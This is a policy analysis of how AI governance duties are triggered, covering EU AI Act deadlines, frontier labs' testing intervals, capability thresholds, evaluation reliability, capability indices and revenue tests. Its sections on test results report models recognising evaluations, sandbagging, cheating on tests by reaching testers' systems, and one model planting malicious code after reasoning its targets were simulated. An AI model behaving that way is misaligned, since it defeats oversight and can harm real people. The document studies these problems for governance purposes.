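A developer can't delay a duty tied to the calendar by splitting a training run or buying more inference. Laws and company policies set start dates for duties, such as 2 August 2025 for the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and intervals for repeating them, such as testing models every six months. A start date or interval fails if too much changes before the duty begins or is next repeated.

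### The EU's start dates for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which it defines by their use, not by training compute. One group, under Annex III, covers uses such as identifying people by their faces, screening job applicants and assisting judges. The other, under Annex I, covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. The original Act applied these rules to the Annex III group from 2 August 2026 and to the Annex I group from 2 August 2027.

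By late 2025, the technical standards for complying with the Act were behind schedule, and so was the setting up of national authorities to supervise companies. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, gave these delays as the reason for a new timetable. Companies would face much higher costs if they had to comply before the standards were ready.

The Commission wanted the rules' start date to depend on its own decision that standards, guidelines or other support were ready. The rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to Annex I systems twelve months after it. If the decision came too late or not at all, the rules would have applied anyway from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

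The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept those two latest dates but dropped the link to standards. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules start whether or not the standards are ready, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (a 16-month delay) and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (a 12-month delay). The regulation's preamble gives legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays as reasons for having the supporting measures ready in time.

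Under the proposal, the rules could have started earlier than under the final law, but never later. If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 September 2026, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 1 March 2027, nine months before the date in the final law. The EU gave up that chance in exchange for a date that companies can plan for, whereas the proposal might have given them only six months' notice.

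The two designs also give companies different incentives. Companies help write technical standards, and under the proposal those that wanted more time would have had a reason to work slowly. Under the final law, companies must comply from a fixed date even if the standards are late, so they have a reason to finish the standards on time. But this works only if companies believe the date won't change, and the EU has already moved it once.

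The European Commission estimated that its whole package of amendments would save €297 million to €433 million. It published a staff paper on the effects but no impact assessment, because it regarded the amendments as technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. That argument is weak for the dates that apply to high-risk systems, because a delay also postpones protection for the people those systems assess, and the Commission could have compared a long delay with a short one.

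Legislators used the same law to bring in other duties quickly. They banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material, which the Commission had not proposed. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than five months after the date of the regulation. Legislators also gave providers of existing generative systems until that day to mark their output as AI-generated, two months earlier than the Commission had suggested.

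The law firm Steptoe notes that the regulation neither suspends nor defers the rules for general-purpose models, so the duties attached to the 10^25 FLOP threshold have continued to apply.

A provider can avoid a start date by launching early. A high-risk system that is on the EU market before the rules begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Selling a single unit in time exempts later units of the same type and model. A provider that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The postponement gave providers of Annex III systems another 16 months to launch exempt products. The EU is stricter with older general-purpose models, whose providers must all comply by 2 August 2027.

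### From three months to six

An interval has to be short enough that a model can't go from safe to dangerous between two tests. Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to running full tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. The policy also aimed for a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level, so that a model that had just passed could increase fourfold in effective compute and still be safe.

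Anthropic used the calendar trigger because effective compute didn't capture all progress. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explains that the company had no good way to measure gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and the software around a model, so it counted the months in which such gains could accumulate.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months. Its stated reason, in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that testing every three months forced teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. This is a serious argument, because a hurried test that misses a dangerous ability gives false reassurance, which may be worse than waiting three months for a careful test. But Anthropic could have kept a short test every three months and added a thorough one every six months.

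The new wording was looser in other ways too. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a model needed full testing, and critics objected that this set no schedule. A full round of tests was now due after six months, and the company would ideally finish it within about another month, so two completed rounds could be seven months apart. Under the 2023 policy, the company had to finish within three months, and it once missed that deadline by three days.

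Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to show how large a buffer should be. The interval's length then had no stated margin to justify it, although the company still had to forecast informally how much its models might improve before the next round of testing.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, has no effective-compute trigger for testing. Instead, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks. It also promises an extra analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, either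 from acting against its developers' intentions or from automating research, it promises an extra analysis within 30 days.

| Anthropic's policy | Trigger tied to progress | Calendar trigger | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | 3 months | Complete full tests |
| 2024 and 2025 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | 6 months | Begin full tests, ideally finishing within about a month |
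| 2026 | A model that the company judges significantly more capable or riskier | 3 to 6 months | Publish a risk report, or an extra analysis of one model |

Under a "three to six months" schedule, the company can take six months every time. A report may also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced that allowance in July 2026 so that staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice. As a result, the public could be relying on information seven months old just before a new report appears.

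The triggers tied to progress now depend on Anthropic's own judgement of what counts as significant. The earlier trigger, a fourfold rise in effective compute, was also hard for outsiders to check, but employees could compare that figure with the company's records.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, found the rewrite better than they first thought. They worried that Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and that some people had lost trust in its commitments as a result. They also objected that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. But they valued the coverage of internal models and the explanations of why the company chose to go ahead. The rewrite thus broadened the regular review but weakened the consequences of a bad result.

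California law now requires more frequent reports than this policy does. SB 53 requires large developers to report quarterly to the state, though not to the public. Williams and Freund compare the contents of these quarterly reports with those of the risk reports.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

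These multiples can be converted into months. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, effective compute doubles in about 4 months, quadruples in about 8 and grows sixfold in about 10. OpenAI would have tested roughly twice as often as Anthropic if both had relied on effective compute alone. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the calendar trigger would usually have come first.

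Both of the other companies replaced their multiples in 2025. OpenAI tied its assessments to new deployments that might plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds. Google DeepMind adopted regular early-warning tests, with an alert level low enough to leave room for progress before the next round. This margin serves the same purpose as Anthropic's original buffer, but Google DeepMind did not publish its size.

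### How far models move between two dates

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks their time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, then over t months they grow by a factor of

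2^(t/3.6)

| Period | Where it applies | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Anthropic's testing interval in 2023 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | Anthropic's interval since 2024 | 3.2 times |
| 7 months | The same interval with a month's delay | 3.8 times |
| 12 months | California's yearly review of its definitions | 10 times |
| 16 months | The EU's postponement for Annex III systems | 22 times |

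Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests while progress was speeding up. In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that pace they grow 1.8-fold in six months, but they now grow that much in three. Anthropic would have to go back to testing every three months to allow no more growth between tests than a six-month interval did at the older pace.

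METR's estimate is based mostly on software tasks, and the longest horizons it reports, up to 27 hours, come from tasks whose answers testers can check. Progress may be slower in work where success is harder to judge, such as laboratory biology. A model that succeeds half the time may be far from reliable. The result also depends on how much computation the model is allowed to use, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

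The same six-month interval could be harmless early on and far too long later, because a model's danger does not grow in proportion to its time horizon. An attacker gains little when the horizon rises from two-minute tasks to six-minute tasks. But a rise from 10 hours to 32 takes the model past the 20 hours that an expert would need for the institute's simulated attack on a computer network.

The 22-fold figure probably overstates what the public loses from the EU's postponement. The EU wrote the high-risk rules to address problems such as bias, unreliable behaviour and a lack of transparency. A recruitment tool can treat applicants unfairly even if it can't work alone for a day. Better models matter mainly because companies will probably trust them with more decisions. More high-risk systems may then be in use before the rules begin, and many of them will be exempt.

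A developer could set its interval by the margin that its last tests showed. If a dangerous ability requires a time horizon m times as long as the model's, the model will reach it after

t = 3.6 × log₂(m)

months at METR's pace. A model at a quarter of the dangerous level has about seven months, and a model at half of it has less than four. If testing takes a month, the next round must begin that much sooner. The interval would then shorten automatically as the model approached the danger, but the developer would have to know where the danger begins and trust that the trend will hold.

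Anthropic's 2025 policy included a version of this. If a model was just below a capability threshold, the official responsible for the policy could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before stronger safeguards were in place. But using this power was optional, and the policy did not shorten the six-month interval in such cases.

### What the calendar catches

Regular reviews cover models that a developer uses but has not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on unreleased models. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that one of them, Model 2, was more capable than the company's best public model at the time, and that staff were already using it heavily to write software and automate engineering. A duty that began at release would not yet have applied to it.

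The difference matters more when releases stop. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. During such a pause, nothing triggers a duty tied to general release, but the next risk report is still due within six months of the last one.

Safeguards can also fail while the model stays the same. The August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in contractors' work, across 133 million exchanges (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). No compute threshold or test of a new model's abilities would have detected this. Regular reporting makes a company check again, but the company can check the wrong things, and here it did not find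 the lapse quickly. The lapse must have begun before the previous February, when Anthropic published a more favourable verdict that it later had to downgrade.

A release trigger can also miss a series of small improvements. Suppose a developer updates a model five times in six months, each update makes it 1.3 times as capable by some measure, and the rule compares each version only with the one before. No single update looks significant, but together they make the model 3.7 times as capable. A test every six months would measure the whole change, including any gains from new tools or better prompts.

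Dates also suit work that a developer controls. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a target of 1 January 2027 for building an internal method of finding ways past its biological-weapons filters. The method had to be at least as good as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic finished on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anyone can check whether a company has declared such a goal complete on time, but a company that sets its own deadlines can choose easy ones.

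A developer can't postpone a fixed date by changing its training method, distilling a larger model or moving computation from training to use. It also doesn't need to forecast its own progress to know when the next test is due. A fixed interval therefore works best as an upper limit on the time between tests, alongside a trigger that brings the next test forward when a model improves quickly. Anthropic's 2023 policy combined the two, requiring a test at whichever came first.

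## Can test results trigger duties reliably?

A fixed date can set when a company tests its models. Its response usually depends on the results, because most company policies tie their strongest safeguards to what a model can do.

### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes these policies as conditional red lines, which require a company to have certain protections in place if its model gains a certain dangerous ability.

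The company first works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by guiding someone with little training through making a biological weapon. It then defines the ability a model would need for this as the capability threshold. Nobody can safely test that whole ability, so the company chooses tests that stand in for parts of it. Testers might ask the model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, or compare how well beginners plan a task with and without its help. If the results suggest that the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter protection of the weights.

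The table gives the misuse thresholds in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

| Company | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower level: significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Upper level: replacing the scarce experts needed to develop a new one | None |
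| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat. "Critical": enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making one without human intervention | "High": automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws. "Critical": doing this against many well-defended critical systems without human intervention |
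| Google DeepMind | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

None of these thresholds is a test score. Anthropic's upper biological level comes closest to a measurable standard. A model reaches it if a well-funded team with recent PhDs could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic still has to judge whether its test results show this.

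Reaching a threshold may also change less than the if-then design suggests. At the upper biological threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal the model. But it promises only to extend its own existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

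California and the EU have built on companies' own thresholds instead of specifying what test result is too high. California's SB 53 leaves large developers to set thresholds in their safety frameworks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a framework. Providers of systemic-risk models can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks them to divide each serious risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Every signatory must assess the risk of cyberattacks, which Anthropic's own policy leaves out.

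### The same result for every training method

Test results are an attractive trigger because they measure a model's ability however the developer obtained it. If a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP can break into a network as well as one trained with 10^26, both should get the same result and trigger the same duty. Training more efficiently doesn't help a developer avoid the threshold either.

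Tests can also detect changes that barely affect compute. Before the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Training compute would have been almost the same either way, so both versions would fall on the same side of nearly any compute threshold. A threshold of 85% on the hacking test would have separated them.

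It is less clear how much safer the change made the model. The model failed about twice as many tasks as it would have otherwise, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. Moonshot also published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with suitable data can try to teach the model what it missed. Testers of an open-weight model therefore need to try this too, because an attacker doesn't have to use the model as published.

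### What a low score proves

A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. Trying to bring it out is called elicitation, and includes writing better prompts, supplying tools, fine-tuning the model and letting it compute for longer. The token budget alone can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the best models managed much longer tasks when they had more tokens.

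Safety training can also hide an ability. A model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses will do badly on a biology test, even if it is able to answer the questions. Developers therefore often test a version they have not trained to refuse.

Rare successes are especially easy to miss. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts at a break-in, testers need about 300 attempts to cut their chance of missing the ability to 5%, or about 3,000 if it succeeds in only 0.1%. An attacker who can make more attempts than the testers may find an ability they missed.

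A policy can fix the amount of elicitation effort in advance. Anthropic's 2023 policy set it at 1% of training compute. For a model with 10^11 active parameters that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, that would be enough for about 450 sets of a thousand attempts, with each attempt a million tokens long. In October 2024 the company replaced the figure with a requirement to match the effort it expected from potential attackers. The new standard is closer to the actual danger, but an outsider can check a percentage more easily than a guess about attackers.

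A company can also reverse the burden of proof. The same revision required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, so weak evidence counted against the model. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. This approach protects the public against poor elicitation, but it also puts safeguards on some models that don't need them. That is a fairly minor drawback when the safeguards are filters, but it would be a very serious one if the duty were to halt training.

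### Models that recognise a test

Test results are a poor guide if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that models can recognize a test from inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

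A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic checked for this with interpretability tools, which let researchers examine a model's internal workings. In 43% of its transcripts from automated behaviour tests, the tools linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

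The published rate at which a model suspects it is being tested matters less than how much that suspicion changes its behavior, which is not reported. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but only 1% of situations it believes are tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, testers will see it misbehave in about 1.4% of them, a seventh of the real rate. If suspicion doesn't change its behavior, the test result is unaffected.

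Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During one of the institute's cyber tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people unconnected with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

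The main worry with tests of dangerous abilities is sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. Fine-tuning the model to do well on the task may reveal abilities it was hiding. Tests of good behaviour have no equally simple remedy, because a model that behaves well only to pass gives the same answers as one that would behave well anyway.

Cheating can inflate a score. AISI has caught models trying to cheat in its capability tests, and it treats its count of cases as a minimum because its monitor may miss some. In one cyber test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. A model that steals the answers hasn't shown the ability the test was meant to measure, though breaking into the testers' computers would show a different dangerous ability.

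Testing can be dangerous. After the July incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had given the models internet access because real attackers have it, so tighter controls make the tests safer but may make the models look weaker. A law that relies on such tests should state what a developer must do while no valid result is available, because a pause in testing would delay any duty that begins only after a positive result.

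### When the best models solve everything

A benchmark stops distinguishing between the leading models once they solve nearly all of it. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

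Saturation doesn't affect a threshold well below full marks, since a model that scores 97.6% has clearly passed 50%. It becomes a problem when a regulator needs a higher threshold, or when a developer uses low scores to show that a model is safe. Once a model correctly answers nearly every written question about laboratory work, the developer needs stronger evidence, such as a trial of what beginners can do in a real laboratory with the model's help. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a new model may be ready before the trial of the old one ends.

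In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Its 2026 policy doesn't specify which tests will decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The company can replace a saturated test at once, but outsiders no longer know in advance which results would show that a model has reached the threshold. A law could keep the threshold stable by describing the ability in words and letting a regulator update the list of accepted tests, as long as each new test made it at least as hard for a dangerous model to appear harmless as the old one did.

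### Results that arrive too late

By the time a developer can run a full test, thieves may have had months to steal the weights, and staff may already be using the model in their work. Company thresholds address these early risks unevenly. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level. But OpenAI can apply safeguards during development only if it learns early enough that a model is heading for the "Critical" level.

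Testing now also covers the use of AI inside the companies that develop it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents with access to a company's code and computers might do harm there without the public ever using them, so a test just before release would come too late.

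Developers can get earlier results by testing partly trained versions or by forecasting from smaller models. Both methods assume that ability grows fairly smoothly. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its analysis was limited partly by the possibility that dangerous abilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale. Early testing can therefore catch some problems sooner, but a developer still has to secure the weights before the results come in, so training compute is a better trigger for that duty than test results.

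### Who interprets the results?

The developer usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company must obtain an outside review only if a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out information needed to judge the risk. A model that crossed only a biological threshold would not require one. Since April 2026, however, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, has been able to request a review even when these conditions are not met.

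Anthropic can also change the thresholds. In May 2026 it revised its upper biological threshold, saying the new version fit the danger more closely. The change may well be an improvement, but when a company rewrites a threshold its own models are approaching, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting the threshold or changing it for convenience.

An outside check in October 2026 showed both the value and the limits of review. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact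 the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

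A member of the public reading the same report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. The agreement on low risk is also temporary, because it depends on limits that each new model may remove. Anthropic would then have to rely more on evidence that its models behave well, the kind of evidence that test awareness weakens most.

Reviewers have had more evidence in other cases. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, also drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic provided the evidence voluntarily both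 times, and a regulator could not count on every developer to do the same.

Better access would not solve every problem. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have just taught the models to do well on them. Hacking tests are more reliable, because an outsider can see whether a break-in worked. A legislature could therefore rely more on test results for cyberattacks than for misalignment, where two competent reviewers may disagree about what the same result means.

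### General scores instead of specific dangers

A test for a specific danger helps a developer choose the right safeguard. If a test shows that a model can help beginners make a weapon, the developer can filter questions about weapons. But the developer has to think of the danger first and build a test for it. A general score, which combines results from many benchmarks, doesn't require anyone to predict how a model might do harm.

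The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is a score of this kind. It treats the result of a given model on a given benchmark as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here P is the expected share of problems solved, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results together. This lets it compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

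The formula also explains saturation. If a is 0.2, ten more points of ability raise a model's expected score from 27% to 73% on a benchmark in the middle of its range. For a model already 20 points above the difficulty, the same ten points raise it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. The index can still track progress because harder benchmarks can measure gains that saturated ones barely show. A developer would also find it harder to lower its model's index score unnoticed, because the model would have to do badly on many tests at once.

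But the index, like training compute, is not much help in detecting a particular danger. Removing cyberattack material from a model's training data, as Moonshot did, might greatly change its hacking ability while barely affecting its average score across many subjects. A specialised biological model could be dangerous despite a very low general score.

### The proposal for 205 points

General scores may suit duties that don't concern one particular danger. In a LessWrong article from 19 November, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that AI companies devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the ECI, and a larger share as models improve further.

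The figure of 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs at the lower end of estimates. The 205 points appear to come from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and that from the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack was GPT-6 Astra, at 169 points. If every five points double the danger, and the hack cost $4.5 billion, an AI attack would match Chernobyl at

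169 + 5 × log₂(700 / 4.5) ≈ 205

The result depends heavily on the assumption of five points per doubling, which ptd admits is greatly simplified. The dollar figure for the hack matters much less, since using $3 billion or $6 billion would move the threshold only to 208 or 203.

| Points that double the danger | Increase in danger from 169 to 205 | Threshold by the same argument |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 times | 191 |
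| 5 | 147 times | 205 |
| 9 | 16 times | 235 |

At 17 points a year, models would go from 169 to 191 in about 15 months, to 205 in about two years and to 235 in nearly four years. That rate is roughly the recent pace if GPT-5 was at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra was at 169 about a year later.

The figure of five points per doubling comes from an older relationship between the index and METR's time horizons. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, it would mean about 17 points a year, which fits the recent pace. But according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), Anthropic's own version of the index rises 29 points a year on METR's graph. If the two versions share a scale, which is uncertain, each doubling now corresponds to nearly nine points, and the threshold would move to about 232.

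Even a stable link with time horizons would not show that danger doubles at the same rate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a moderate recent rise in the index greatly increased how much research work AI could do. Equal steps on the index can therefore have very unequal effects. Theft may follow another pattern, because the damage from an attack on an exchange also depends on how much money the exchange holds and how well it defends itself. One hack and one nuclear accident are too few data points to fit any curve.

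ptd defends the proposal mainly as a precedent that companies might accept, and readily concedes that it is not enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI better than top human experts at nearly everything would arrive at about 210 points, only five above the proposed threshold. A commitment that began at 205 would leave a few months to prepare at 17 points a year. A company that wanted the extra safety research to influence the design of such a system would have to start earlier.

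A public index also misses models that companies have not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that counting Anthropic's unreleased models changes how fast its technology appears to be improving. If the duty began only when a public model reached 205, a company could pass that score with an internal model and delay releasing it. The rule would need to cover internal models, and Epoch AI or another outsider would need access to test them.

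Someone would also have to check how the company used its compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular, externally audited reports that separate compute for AI research, safety research and serving customers. The auditors would have to decide what belongs in each category. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell, so a company that counted all such training as safety work might reach 25% without doing anything new.

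## Should duties depend on the size of the developer or the number of users?

Companies already record their revenue, and most know how many customers they have, so a duty tied to either figure needs no new test or expert interpretation. Revenue and research spending measure the size of the developer, while user numbers measure the reach of a model, and the two can differ widely. A bank that trains a model for its own staff may have billions in revenue and no outside users. Millions of people can use a start-up's free model before the company has any revenue.

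### California's $500 million test

California's SB 53 applies its $500 million revenue test only to developers that have already passed its compute threshold. The test counts gross revenue from all products in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of parent companies, subsidiaries and other companies under the same control. A developer therefore can't stay below $500 million by booking its sales through a sister company.

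| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Publish basic facts, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Also summarise the risk assessments and outside evaluators' part in them |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it yearly |
| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
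| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the state | No extra duty |
| Whistleblowers | Don't silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The limit on penalties in the last row weakens the duties in the middle column. A smaller frontier developer that hid a critical incident would break the law, but the act sets civil penalties only for large developers. Safety staff can still sue a developer of any size for retaliation.

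Using the previous year's revenue also delays the heavier duties. A developer that earned $400 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2027, no matter how capable its models became during 2026.

In early July 2025, California's SB 53 had no revenue test and covered anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Amendments that month added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million. The committee listed the increase among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the law was weaker after lobbying by the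 tech industry.

The September changes weakened the bill for some developers but strengthened it for others by creating the lower tier. A developer with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under the $100 million test but has a few under the final law. A developer with $300 million lost most of its duties.

The July draft also required the Attorney General to alert the legislature and submit a proposal if less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The final law has no such duty. It requires a yearly review to keep the definition of a large developer aimed at "well-resourced" ones, so the revenue test mainly reflects who can afford to comply.

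A single revenue threshold also makes a growing company's duties jump from one year to the next. EU legislators softened a similar jump in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It extends some of the AI Act's relief for small and medium-sized companies to slightly larger ones.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, whatever the properties of their individual models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research and development for advanced general-purpose models, or plans to spend that much in the current year. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on compute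 alone. Because planned spending counts, a developer would know before it trained anything that the law applied.

Their main argument is that much of the danger comes from a company's research as a whole. A foreign government might steal a valuable but poorly guarded training method, or an unvetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Neither risk depends on how much compute a particular model used. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a company has a very capable agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. The weaker model might not worry a regulator, but the agent could use its knowledge.

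Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is one reason US law largely regulates banks as companies. A widely used AI system resembles the bank's product, because its safety depends on the developer's continuing work against new attacks.

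Regulating the company also avoids deciding when a changed model becomes a new one. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, and leaves large developers to define "substantially" in their own frameworks. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a company would report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. It would also report whenever it made a decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

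Tying duties to a company's spending also gives it no reason to avoid testing for dangerous abilities, because its spending stays the same whatever the tests find. If its duties began only when it found a dangerous ability, it could delay them by not testing.

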